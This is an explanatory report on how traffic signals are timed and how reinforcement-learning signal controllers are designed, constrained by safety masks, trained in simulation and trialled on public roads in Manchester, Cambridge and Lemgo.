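# Lessons from deploying learning controllers on public road traffic signals

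## How does a traffic signal decide who goes?

Traffic signals divide the time at a junction among streams of vehicles and pedestrians that cannot safely cross at once. A signal controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet, switches the lights, and most controllers follow either a preset timetable or simple rules written by engineers. Since the 1970s, some cities have added adaptive controllers, software that keeps recalculating signal timing from live traffic data. In the 2020s, a few have tried learned controllers, whose decision rule comes from training instead of being written by an engineer. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns by trial and error, mostly in simulation, to maximise a numerical score. Adaptive control has a much longer record on real streets than learned control, so it matters which of the two a headline about "AI traffic lights"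 describes.

### Dividing the time

A phase is a set of vehicle or pedestrian movements that get a green light together. The cycle is the time for one full sequence of phases, and a phase's split is its share of that time. Engineers also set an offset, the lag between the cycles of neighbouring junctions, so that vehicles leaving one junction on green reach the next in time for its green. The offset stays constant only if both junctions have the same cycle length or one cycle is exactly half as long as the other.

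Take a main road 70 feet (21 metres) wide that crosses a side road of 40 feet, with traffic at 30 mph and one phase for each road. Green cannot pass straight from one road to the other. A yellow light first warns drivers to stop, and then a red clearance, or all-red, holds both roads while the last vehicles get out of the way. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, a US handbook that a second edition has since replaced, gives a formula for the two intervals together, which on level ground comes to:

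yellow + red clearance = t + v/(2a) + (W + l)/v

Here t is the driver's reaction time (1 second), v the approach speed (44 feet per second), a the braking rate (10 feet per second squared), W the width to cross and l the length of a vehicle (20 feet). Side-road traffic has to cross the wide main road, so it needs 5.2 seconds in all, made up of 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 of red clearance. Main-road traffic has a shorter distance to cross and needs 4.6 seconds in all. The two changes take about 10 seconds of every cycle, which engineers count as lost time. Short cycles mean more changes per hour and so more lost time, which is why busy junctions run long cycles.

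The minimum green stops a light from changing before drivers have reacted to it. The manual lists 7 to 15 seconds as typical for major roads with limits up to 40 mph, and 2 to 10 seconds for local streets. Pedestrians often need a longer green. Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), a chapter of California's signal rules, recommends at least 7 seconds of walk time, when people may start crossing, and permits 4 where pedestrian numbers do not require more. A clearance time follows, long enough for someone who set off at the last moment to finish crossing at 3.5 feet per second. On the 70-foot road that is 20 seconds, or 27 with the walk time. People cross the main road while the side road has its green, and the last 5 seconds or so can overlap with the side road's yellow and red clearance. The side-road green therefore has to last about 22 seconds in any cycle with a walk signal.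 Pedestrian recall turns on the walk signal every cycle without anyone pressing a button. Where recall is off and nobody presses the button, the side-road green can be much shorter.

New software normally works inside these limits. *Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing* (Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues, 2020) describes an adaptive system at three junctions in Richardson, Texas. The existing commercial controllers still enforced the safety requirements, and the new software only sent timing commands. If conflicting greens ever appear, a separate device called the conflict monitor switches the junction's signals to flashing.

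### Detecting road users

The most common detector is the inductive loop, a coil of wire under the road surface that sends the controller a pulse when a vehicle passes over it or stops on it. A loop at the stop line detects waiting vehicles, and one several hundred feet back detects vehicles as they approach. With loops alone, Torabi and colleagues could not tell which road a vehicle would take out of a junction, whether it would reach the next signal or turn off into a residential street, or exactly how long the queue was in each lane. They estimated these using probabilities from past counts.

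Cameras and radar cover a larger area than loops in the pavement, so they can follow a queue as it grows. In late 2023 and early 2024, 221 state highway districts with signals answered a national survey. The U.S. Department of Transportation found that 82 percent of them used loops, 78 percent used video and 77 percent used radar. Most districts use more than one type. About a fifth also use magnetometers, which detect the disturbance a vehicle makes in the earth's magnetic field, and a similar share use infrared or thermal sensors. Pedestrians usually have to press a button to be detected. Caltrans also allows passive detectors, some of which can track a slow walker and lengthen the clearance time to match.

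### Fixed plans and simple rules

Fixed-time control uses no traffic measurements. The signals repeat a preset plan for anywhere from 15 minutes to several hours, then switch to the next plan at a scheduled time.

To calculate such a plan for a single junction, engineers have long used a formula that F. V. Webster of Britain's Road Research Laboratory published in 1958. It gives the cycle length that roughly minimises average delay:

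C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

L is the lost time per cycle, and Y is the sum of the phases' flow ratios. A phase's flow ratio is the rate at which vehicles arrive divided by the rate at which a standing queue drains on green. Suppose the main road has a flow ratio of 0.4, the side road has 0.3, and the lost time is 10 seconds. Then C = 20/0.3, or about 67 seconds. Subtracting the lost time leaves about 57 seconds of green, and splitting that 4 to 3 gives the main road about 32 seconds and the side road about 24.

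If traffic leaving a stadium raises the side road's flow ratio to 0.45 while the main road's falls to 0.3, Webster's formula gives an 80-second cycle, with 28 seconds of green for the main road and 42 for the side road. The fixed plan still gives them 32 and 24 seconds, so the side road has green for 36 percent of the cycle when it needs 45 percent. If a queue drains at 1,800 vehicles an hour, the side road's queue grows by about three vehicles every cycle, or some 150 in an hour, while the main road has more green time than it needs.

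An engineer who foresaw the match could have stored a plan for it, but most towns do not have the traffic counts to prepare one. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues wrote in *SCOOT* (1981), a report from Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory, that the data behind fixed plans were often months or years out of date. Research by Bell in 1986, cited by the University of Leeds, estimated that a fixed plan adds about 3 percent to delay for each year it ages, compared with an adaptive system. Fixed plans remain in use because they are cheap and predictable, and because they do not need detectors, which can break.

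Actuated control adds detectors and a few rules. When a vehicle arrives on red, a detector registers it as a call. The other road then keeps its green until the gap between vehicles crossing its detector exceeds a set interval, called the passage time, or until the green reaches its maximum length. The Federal Highway Administration gives 40 to 60 seconds as a typical maximum on a major road. The controller can also skip a phase that has no call. In semi-actuated control, only the side road has detectors, and the main road keeps its green until one of them registers a call.

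With detectors on both roads, an actuated signal responds to the stadium crowd within its first cycle. When a gap appears in main-road traffic, the side-road green starts early and continues while the queue drains. But the signal responds only to gaps and calls, so one late car on the main road can extend the green there while thirty wait on the side road. When both roads are busy enough that every green reaches its maximum, the signal effectively runs a fixed plan.

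### Adaptive control by engineered rules

SCOOT, the Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique, came out of British government research that began in 1973. Its loops sit as far upstream of the stop line as possible, ideally just past the previous junction, so that they register vehicles many seconds before those vehicles reach the signal. A central computer takes each street's usual travel time, works out when the vehicles will arrive, adds those that meet a red to a modelled queue and drains the queue at a preset rate on green. Hunt and colleagues describe three separate routines that use this model:

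- A few seconds before each change of lights, the split routine compares changing earlier, on schedule or later, by no more than a few seconds. It picks whichever option keeps the busiest approach furthest from full capacity.
- Once a cycle, the offset routine tests whether moving the whole junction a few seconds earlier or later would shorten the queues on the streets around it.
- At intervals of at least two and a half minutes, the cycle routine lengthens or shortens the common cycle of a group of junctions by a few seconds, aiming to run the busiest of them at about 90 percent of capacity.

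In a 50-junction network, the split routine alone makes about 6,000 decisions an hour, and about two-thirds of them leave the timing unchanged. The steps are small by design, because an abrupt change of plan adds to delay during a transition that can last two or more cycles, and because a few bad decisions from a faulty detector do little harm if each changes the timing by only a few seconds. Small steps also make SCOOT slower to respond. At the stadium junction, it would move green time to the side road a few seconds at a time and take several minutes to finish. If the junction ran independently, the 90 percent target would then produce a 60-second cycle with greens of 20 and 30 seconds. That is shorter than Webster's 80 seconds because the target lets the junction run closer to capacity. But if a busier junction in the same group needed a 100-second cycle, the stadium junction would have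 to run at 100 seconds too, or at 50.

SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, dates from the same decade. It measures how many vehicles cross its detectors and how long the detectors stand empty, and it adjusts the cycle length, splits and offsets every cycle. Control is less centralised than in SCOOT, with regional computers setting the strategy for an area and each local controller varying its own timing within the limits they allow. The side road would again get its extra green a little at a time, over several cycles.

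MOVA (Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation) is a British method from the 1980s for junctions that stand alone, so it has no offset to manage. Like actuated control, it can end a green at any moment, but instead of using the gap rule, it holds the green only if that would save approaching vehicles more delay than it would add for those waiting at red. The one late car on the main road would therefore lose its green to the thirty on the side road. When queues no longer clear, MOVA switches to getting as many vehicles through as it can.

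Surtrac, first tried at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, treats signal control as a scheduling problem. Torabi and colleagues compare the junction to a single machine in a factory, and each approaching group of vehicles to a job that the machine has to process whole. Detectors far up each approach register the groups, and the junction's computer searches for the order that gets them through with the least delay. It sends the expected outflow to the next junctions downstream, which add those vehicles to their own schedules. The calculation can repeat every second, and the system needs no central computer or common cycle. With Surtrac, the first cars from the stadium would change the schedule before they reached the stop line, if the detectors picked them up.

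### Learned controllers

SCOOT, SCATS, MOVA and Surtrac all react to live traffic, but none of them is a learned controller, even though Surtrac grew out of artificial intelligence research. In each, engineers wrote down what counts as a good decision and how to find one, so an engineer who later takes over the system can read the rule and predict roughly how it will handle traffic from a stadium crowd.

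A learned controller instead uses a policy, a trained rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the next action from the latest sensor readings. The readings may be queue lengths or vehicle positions from cameras. Every few seconds, the policy typically chooses whether to hold the present phase or switch to another, so it could give the side road its long green at once. Whether it would do so depends on the traffic it met in training, and an engineer can't tell from the settings in the cabinet, so someone has to test it.

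The two kinds of controller can look identical from the pavement. According to 2021 slides on the Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Signals Pilot*, a trial in Cambridge, England, the supplier, Vivacity, first took control of one site on 7 July with an algorithm that the slides mark as "not AI". Its learned agent was still training in simulation, and the partnership expected it to take control of the same site a month or two later. The sensors and control unit for both were already in place.

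A traffic signal can also use machine learning only to detect road users, with a timing rule that isn't learned. Transport for London's *TfL unveils ambitious five-year plan to cut congestion* (2026) describes cameras that use AI to tell pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and lorries apart. It also describes FUSION, the city's newer adaptive system, which a later upgrade could connect to AI sensors.

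### Software that only advises

Some products regarded as AI traffic control don't control the signals directly. Google's Green Light uses Google Maps driving data to estimate how traffic moves through a junction and suggests changes, such as a different offset between two neighbouring signals. A city engineer decides whether to enter the changes, and the signal then runs the revised plan just as it ran the old one. TRANSYT, an older British program, also searches for good fixed plans offline. Many US agencies log detector and signal events in fine detail so that staff can spot bad timing or broken equipment, though a 2026 report from the National Academies found that use varies widely between states. All of these methods lead to changes only after a surge in traffic, such as the stadium crowd, has passed.

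### How common adaptive control is

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025) gives the newest US figures, which come from the same national survey. It reports that 36 percent of state highway districts with signals use adaptive control, as do 21 percent of local agencies. Of the state districts that have it, 86 percent use it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions. Based on the low and high ends of the survey's coverage bands, the average state district has adaptive control at between 3 and 11 percent of its signals. Coverage varies more among local agencies. Of those with adaptive control, 55 percent use it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions, and 11 percent use it at every junction.

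An older figure, that 4 percent of US signals were adaptive, still circulates. Torabi and colleagues cited it in 2020 from earlier work. It can't be combined with the new survey to calculate a growth rate, because the survey counts agencies rather than signals.

Britain and Australia built their own systems early and have used them more. London planned in the mid-2010s to have SCOOT at more than three-quarters of its 6,000 junctions by 2018, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor unveils expanded traffic busting plans*. Use is patchier in the rest of England, where about a third of authorities surveyed had few or no junctions under SCOOT or MOVA, according to Highways Magazine's *England facing traffic light repairs backlog of over £80m*. The owner of SCATS says the system is used at more than 65,000 junctions in 33 countries.

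## How does a reinforcement learning controller run a junction?

A learned controller repeatedly reads the sensors and uses its policy to pick an action, which either changes the lights or leaves them as they are. During training, the controller receives a reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Researchers treat this loop as a Markov decision process, and a designer has to define four parts of it before training starts.

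The state is the list of numbers that describes the junction at one moment. It usually includes the queue in each lane, the vehicles approaching, the current phase and how long that phase has run. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include the time in phase. Without it, the policy couldn't distinguish a green that has just begun from one that has lasted a minute.

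The actions are the choices open to the policy. In the narrowest design, the policy either holds the current phase or switches to the next one in a fixed order. A wider design lets it choose any phase next. Other designs let it set durations. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, fixes the phase order at a simulated junction in Kuwait and lets the policy set each green to between 15 and 60 seconds. In *First steps towards real-world traffic signal control optimisation by reinforcement learning*, the policy only adjusts parameters inside control programmes that traffic engineers wrote.

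The reward is the score for each step, such as minus the number of queueing vehicles. The discount, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With a discount of 0.9, a reward ten decisions away counts 35 percent as much as an immediate one.

*Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, a report by Fang and Sadeh for a U.S. Department of Transportation programme, cites a review of 26 years of research on reinforcement learning for traffic signals. Queue length was the most common choice for both the state (38 percent) and the reward (30 percent). In 62 percent of the work, the policy chose the next phase and its duration, and in 32 percent it adjusted a cycle, for example by changing the splits.

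### One step of learning

Q-learning is the simplest method to follow by hand. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and then choosing the best action at every later step. After each step, it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the new state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate.

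Suppose the main road has a green, and the estimated value of holding it is −20. The controller holds it, and at the next reading eight vehicles are queueing, so the reward is −8. The best action in the new state has a value of −15. With a discount of 0.9, the value of holding based on this experience is −8 + 0.9 × (−15) = −21.5, 1.5 worse than the estimate. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way, to −20.15.

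That tiny correction can change what the lights do. If the estimate for switching was −20.1, the policy would hold the green before the update and switch after it. The training algorithm sometimes picks an action at random to collect evidence about both options. This is harmless in a simulation, but less so when real drivers are waiting.

### Neural networks in place of the table

Early Q-learning kept a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. If eight lanes can each hold between 0 and 20 waiting cars, there are about 38 billion combinations of queues alone. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the values, so experience with a queue of nine also improves the estimate for a queue of ten. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020), Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues fed such a network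 the last 12 seconds of detector readings from a modelled junction in Greater Manchester. It had two outputs, one for the main road's phase and one for the side roads'. Policy-gradient methods instead use a network that gives a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) removes the incentive for large changes in these probabilities. With a 20 percent limit, an update gains nothing by raising an action's probability from 0.50 to beyond 0.60, so one lucky stretch of traffic can't overturn the policy.

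Neither value-based nor policy-gradient methods perform best in every study. Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, tested three algorithms on a model of a German junction and got the best results from PPO, a policy-gradient method. Cabrejas Egea, Zhang and Walton (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, simulated a crossroads with two phases and found that their best deep Q-network, a value-based method, caused about a fifth less delay than a policy-gradient method, which did only slightly better than MOVA.

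A designer can train one policy for several junctions or a separate policy for each. Fang and Sadeh point out that joint training takes a lot of computing, while separate training can produce policies that work against each other. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each junction has its own policy and neighbouring junctions share information. In a calibrated model of a corridor in Coral Gables, Florida, delay was 5 to 20 percent lower than under actuated control.

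### The Lemgo design

Most research on reinforcement learning for traffic signals has used invented junctions. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller designed from the start to run the real lights at a congested junction in Lemgo, a medium-sized German town. The paper's model used measured traffic, including buses, cyclists and pedestrians, and the eight signal phases already in use there.

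For each lane, the state included the queue length, the number of approaching vehicles, their average speed and how long the first vehicle had waited. It also included how long the first pedestrian at each crossing had waited, the current phase, the phase the policy had requested and how long each of these phases had lasted. The policy requested one of seven phases every second. An eighth phase, with every light red, served only as a transition.

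The reward was minus a weighted sum of queue lengths, the wait of the first vehicle in each lane and the wait of the first pedestrian at each crossing. The designers chose weights that, after scaling, meant 30 metres of queue lowered the reward as much as a 14-second vehicle wait or a 40-second pedestrian wait.

A separate logic unit checked each of the policy's requests against the safety rules before it could reach the lights. Traffic engineers wrote the unit in commercial software that also runs real signals. If a change would have cut short the pedestrians' minimum green, the unit ignored the request and kept the current phase.

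Over 20 simulated rush hours, vehicles waited an average of 38 seconds under PPO, compared with 63 under a rule that always served the longest queue and 96 under fixed-time control. Pedestrians waited an average of 2 seconds under PPO, compared with 16 under fixed-time control. These baselines are weak. None took pedestrians' waits into account, and Müller and colleagues did not compare the policy with actuated control or with an adaptive controller such as MOVA.

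### Rules the policy cannot break

A logic unit that blocks illegal requests keeps the junction safe, but the policy then spends much of its training on requests that have no effect. Müller and Sabatelli instead used action masking, which sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the policy picks one.

For a minimum green, the mask takes one line. As *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) writes it:

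allowed actions = {current phase} if time in phase < minimum green; otherwise all phases

A mask can also enforce a fixed phase order by allowing only the current phase and the next. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the mask through the yellow and red clearance and adds the US controller rules for which phases may run together. The policy has no action that shortens a clearance time, and the controller inserts the full interval whenever the phase changes.

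Müller and Sabatelli drew the phases for Lemgo as a map, with an arrow for each permitted change and a timing condition on each arrow. For example, the phase that lets pedestrians cross the north and south arms must last at least 10 seconds before their light can turn red. They trained five policies with the logic unit and five with the mask. Two of the logic-unit policies got stuck at a poor level of performance, but none of the masked ones did. Among the best three of each, masking cut the longest vehicle wait, averaged over lanes, from 62 to 53 seconds, while the same figure for pedestrians rose from 14 to 19 seconds. The masked policies were better at maximising the reward, which gave pedestrians little weight.

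Masks can also rule out behaviour that is legal but odd. Some of the Lemgo policies ended a green, held every light at red for a few seconds and then gave the green back to the same road because new cars had arrived there. This scored well, but it would exasperate drivers on the other road. Müller and Sabatelli banned it with an extra rule, and performance fell slightly.

A mask enforces only the rules that engineers put into it. The Lemgo mask sets a maximum green time for each phase. In the Greater Manchester model, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues enforced minimum green times and clearance times but set no maximum, so the reward alone determined how long traffic on a quiet road could wait.

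### What the choice of reward does

Drivers care about travel time, but it is hard to use as a reward. It is known only when a journey ends, and by then the controller has made dozens of decisions, any of which could have caused a delay. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) lists the usual substitutes, including queue length, waiting time, speed and throughput (the number of vehicles that get through).

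The choice of substitute reward affects how long vehicles wait. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues trained policies on twelve different rewards at the Manchester junction and kept everything else the same. In light traffic, most of the rewards gave similar results. At 2,400 vehicles an hour, slightly more than the junction could handle, the average wait was 14 seconds with a reward for average speed adjusted for demand, 16 seconds with a queue-length reward, and 29 seconds with a reward for reducing stopped time from one decision to the next, while rewarding throughput gave the worst result.

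A junction's average performance can look good even when one road hardly ever gets a green. Suppose one car waits on the side road while traffic streams along the main road, the policy decides every 5 seconds, and the reward is minus the number of queueing vehicles. If the policy never serves the car, the reward is −1 at every decision, which adds up to −10 with a discount of 0.9. If the policy switches, main-road traffic has to stop, and the junction's total queue might be 3, 6, 8 and 4 vehicles over the next four decisions before it clears. The discounted total is then −17.8, so the policy scores better by leaving the car waiting.

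So holding the main-road green scores better now and at the next decision, because the penalty for the car's tenth minute of waiting is no higher than for its first. The car waits until another pulls up behind it, which raises the penalty for holding to 20, or until a rule forces the signal to change. Engineers call this starvation of the minor approach.

Some researchers square the total queue to discourage long queues. This makes matters worse for the lone car, because the penalty for holding the green is still 10, while the penalty for switching is now about 105. A throughput reward has a similar bias, since a green on the busy road usually lets more vehicles through.

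A reward that penalises the first vehicle's waiting time helps prevent starvation, because the penalty grows with every second. Under the Lemgo weights, a lone car that has waited a minute adds as much penalty as nearly 130 metres of queue, so the main road soon has to stop for it. The average driver may wait longer as a result. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (Raeis and Leon-Garcia, 2021) makes that trade-off explicit with a reward that combines total throughput and a penalty for unequal throughput between two conflicting flows. An engineer sets the weight of the penalty.

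Other designs add safeguards. In *Integrating Transit Signal Priority into Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2024), the policy is penalized when a side-street queue passes a threshold, though a single car would never trigger the penalty. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) limits how long a light may stay green and how many times in a row the controller may skip a phase. The limit on skipping matters at junctions with many phases, because a maximum green forces the policy to leave the main road's phase but not to choose the side road's next.

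Each term added to the reward needs a weight, and the weights are hard to set. In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) warn that small differences in the weights can change the results dramatically. They argue for using queue length alone, which is easier to tune but relies on the mask to ensure that a lone car is served. Which roads and road users deserve more weight is a public policy question, which a designer answers by choosing a reward.

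### From traffic counts to live control

A policy trained on the street would make its early mistakes with real traffic. Müller and colleagues instead trained theirs on 2,000 simulated afternoon rush hours, nearly eight years' worth of weekdays, which took a computer cluster about 90 minutes.

Both teams began by using measurements of real traffic to set up a simulation. At Lemgo, the team counted each type of road user by direction, in five-minute periods from 15:00 to 16:10. They turned the counts into the probability that a new vehicle or pedestrian appears in any given second, so each simulated rush hour was slightly different. In Greater Manchester, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues used three and a half months of flows and journey times from cameras to calibrate the simulation, adjusting it until its traffic matched what the sensors recorded.

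Cabrejas Egea and colleagues then trained the Manchester policies, starting with light traffic and increasing it to more than the junction could carry. Results vary with chance, so they ran the training ten times for each reward and kept the best policy.

Next, engineers freeze the policy, so that its internal numbers no longer change. They can then try it in shadow running, in which the policy receives live sensor data and a computer logs its choices while the old controller keeps running the lights. This exposes bad sensor readings and implausible choices without risk to anyone. It can't show how much delay the policy would save, because the traffic is responding to the old controller. Not every project reports this step. For example, in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, a talk on the Lemgo project, Müller (2024) lists a traffic count, a model, training, and then the upgrade of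 the junction and live use.

Live control also requires a way to detect problems. Vivacity (now spelled VivaCity), the supplier in the Cambridge pilot, built alerts for system faults and poor performance so that its controller could run for long periods without constant human monitoring.

A frozen policy still responds to traffic, because its inputs change from second to second, but it always responds to the same inputs in the same way. A policy that keeps learning on the street could adjust by itself when a new school opens nearby. However, it would have to experiment on drivers, it could learn to respond badly because of a broken detector, and after a few months it would no longer be the policy the city tested.

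As far as the published accounts show, cities have deployed only controllers with frozen policies, which do not keep learning once in use. Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, a 2021 article by Vivacity, describes a policy that trains in simulation and then uses live data to control the junctions. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) describes the same sequence for Lemgo. Neither mentions any learning on the street, and *First steps towards real-world traffic signal control optimisation by reinforcement learning* mentions continuous training after deployment only as a future possibility.

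The Lemgo design reached the road after some changes. The junction's existing detectors could not supply the state, so the team added cameras, radar and wireless links. The reward also changed, to minus the weighted travel times of vehicles and pedestrians, according to Müller's talk. The project ended in August 2022 with a live trial at one junction instead of the ten planned. Vehicles' travel times there fell by about 10 percent. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA called the trial a world first, although Vivacity had already controlled three junctions in Greater Manchester in 2020. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK* describes a successor project, which ran from June 2024 to December 2025. The successor team worked on linked junctions in Bremerhaven but planned to evaluate them only in simulation.

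### Why policies lose performance on the road

A policy trained in simulation learns patterns specific to the simulator as well as patterns of real traffic. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee et al., 2026) sorts the differences between simulation and road by the part of the decision problem they affect: what the policy observes, when and how its actions take effect, how traffic moves, and what the city wants. The researchers trained policies in one simulation and tested them in another, altered to represent the real world, using ten road networks from five real places. Every kind of difference reduced performance, and the largest drops tended to occur on congested networks. Because both environments were simulated and contained only vehicles, the results are more useful for ranking the problems than for predicting how much performance would drop on a real street.

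The delay between a decision and its effect did the most damage. The policies decided every 10 seconds, and in the altered world each decision took effect 20 to 60 seconds later. Real signals have such lags, partly because the law requires them. At the 70-foot crossing described earlier, pedestrians need 27 seconds after the walk symbol lights up before conflicting traffic can go. A policy trained with instant changes would request a green for the current queue, but the queue would be different by the time the signal changed.

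A short field of view hurt performance more than noise or failed detectors. A camera that covers 45 metres of a lane takes in six or seven stationary cars, so the policy receives the same input for a queue of seven as for a queue of twenty. Müller and colleagues built this limit into the Lemgo simulation, with detectors that reached 45 metres on three arms and 30 on the fourth. On the street, a controller can look good on camera while cars queue out of view, so Müller's team also checked travel times in Google's vehicle data for 300 metres in each direction.

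Real drivers and vehicles also differ from simulated ones. Drivers start more slowly in snow, and heavily loaded lorries take longer to clear a queue. Al Rafi and colleagues imitated both effects by changing how closely and how quickly simulated vehicles follow one another. These changes caused smaller losses than delayed decisions did.

Simplified phasing is the easiest of these gaps to avoid, yet it persists. The simulated junctions in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) change from one green to another with 3 seconds of yellow and no red clearance. At the 70-foot road, the two changes in a cycle would then take 6 seconds, while the Federal Highway Administration's formula calls for about 10. A policy trained on such a junction loses too little time at each phase change, so it would change phase too often on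 the street. When Al Rafi and colleagues kept the lost time unchanged but banned some phase changes, the performance losses were among the smallest, and a mask recovered much of them.

The fourth gap arises when the city's aims differ from the reward. A policy trained to cut delay will not optimize for lower emissions or fewer conflicts between vehicles, even if the city council cares about them.

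The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which means training on many altered versions of the simulation in the hope that they cover the real junction. In *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, Müller and Sabatelli (2023) applied it to the Lemgo model, along with meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new conditions. Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 remedies and found that estimating what had changed generally worked better than teaching the policy to ignore the change. When decisions were delayed, predicting the traffic at the moment the lights would change removed most of the loss, while training with the delay removed little. No remedy for problems with sensing, traffic behaviour or mismatched rewards helped on every network. When detectors failed, even the best remedy often made the policy perform worse than it did with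 no remedy.

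## Which learned controllers have run on public roads, and what happened?

Learned controllers have run real traffic signals in Greater Manchester, Cambridge and the German town of Lemgo, and possibly in Beijing. The European trials were small. Their published results for motor traffic range from no gain over the older control to an early report of a 30 percent cut in journey times. Differences in how well engineers had tuned the older control probably explain much of that range. Most of the figures come from the organisations that built the controllers.

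### Greater Manchester

The first trial began in January 2020 at a junction on Manchester's Inner Ring Road, at the border with Salford. VivaCity supplied the sensors and the controller, and Transport for Greater Manchester, which runs the area's signals, let the controller run the lights. Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, partly funded the trial. Two neighbouring junctions followed in mid-2020, according to ITS International's *Vivacity demos AI junction control*. Intelligent Transport's *Transport for Greater Manchester roll out AI controlled traffic junctions* (2020) reports that the controller began running all three at once in September.

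At that stage each junction ran independently. By September 2021 a single agent, VivaCity's term for a trained policy, controlled five junctions along the ring road. An agent that controls several junctions can time a green at one to suit the queue at the next, much as SCOOT does for a group of signals. VivaCity reported in Highways News that the five junctions ran in coordination, but gave no journey times for the whole corridor.

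Later accounts mention more sites. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government programme that also worked with the company, reports trials at 15 junctions in Greater Manchester over four years, though this may include junctions that had sensors but whose lights the agent didn't control. CiTTi Magazine's *Smart junctions the future of signal control* reports sensors at more than 13 junctions and two pedestrian crossings. In these accounts, a single agent controls at most five junctions.

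The most informative test ran at the junction of Trinity Way and Great Ducie Street. The agent controlled it between 7 am and 7 pm as part of an A/B test, in which a junction alternates between two control methods so that both handle roughly the same traffic. This design was especially important in 2021 because traffic had fallen and recovered several times since the first junction went live, about two months before Britain's first pandemic lockdown. A plain before-and-after comparison would mostly have measured the effect of the lockdowns. David Watts, an engineer at Transport for Greater Manchester, told the journalist Searles that the pandemic had "perhaps curtailed" some of the comparisons, but that it also let his team watch the agent respond to very large changes in traffic.

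Nobody watched the Trinity Way junction constantly during the A/B test. The automatic alerts described earlier went to VivaCity's team, at least initially, so the supplier was the first to hear of any trouble.

Early results from this period showed average journey times 30 percent lower on key routes while the agent was in control. The company later gave a lower figure, an average cut of 23 percent in journey times through a junction, which Connecting Cambridgeshire attributes to one junction in Salford in 2021. This may be the same junction, since the ring road runs along the boundary between the two cities. The accounts don't include the number of days, the variation from day to day, or separate times for side roads and pedestrians, so readers can't tell whether 23 percent is a steady effect or an average of very good days and poor ones.

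The percentage also depends on the length of road the team measured. Saving 14 seconds is a 23 percent cut on a one-minute passage through a junction, but less than 5 percent on a five-minute trip that includes the same junction.

VivaCity has also published a 45 percent figure, which is sometimes quoted with the other two. It comes from a simulation of six junctions, so it doesn't measure results on the road. It is also a reduction in waiting time, not journey time, compared with actuated control. Waiting is only part of a journey, so the same number of seconds saved is a larger percentage of waiting time than of journey time.

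In 2021 the company planned to launch a commercial product for congestion in early 2022. The accounts of the trial do not show whether the agent still controls any Manchester junction in 2026.

### Cambridge

The Cambridge trial had a tougher comparison, against the SCOOT and MOVA control systems. The Greater Cambridge Partnership, a joint body of local councils and other local institutions, approved the trial in December 2020. VivaCity named four junctions as the sites when installation began. Three are around Hills Road, a busy area that ran under SCOOT. The fourth, Robin Hood corner, is isolated from other signals and ran under MOVA.

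The Greater Cambridge Partnership introduced the new control in stages. Max Occupancy, a VivaCity algorithm that was "not AI", first took over the junction of Hills Road and Cherry Hinton Road in July 2021. This let engineers look for faults in the sensors, the control unit and a simple rule they could read before a neural network was involved. At Robin Hood corner, the partnership scheduled three months of data collection and simulation between installing the sensors and handing the lights to the learned agent, which it expected to do in November.

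Besides car journeys, it planned to measure bus journey times, how long cyclists waited and how much green time they got, and how many pedestrians waited and for how long.

The new system and MOVA performed about equally well on motor traffic. Mark Nicholson, VivaCity's chief executive, said the pilot had delivered journey times similar to those of "a top-performing recalibrated MOVA8 system" (MOVA8 is a recent version of MOVA). Connecting Cambridgeshire also reports that the new system managed congestion as well as MOVA did, and that it brought significant benefits for walking and cycling.

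Cambridge is the only trial of a learned controller described here in which an outside evaluator made the comparison. The public accounts of the evaluator's findings are summaries by VivaCity and Connecting Cambridgeshire. VivaCity lists three findings, all about the sensors: they were as accurate as loops by day and night, picked up the same variation in traffic, and gave richer data on how road users behave. Better detection of cyclists makes it possible to give them an earlier green, but neither summary covers whether cyclists and pedestrians in Cambridge waited less, or by how much.

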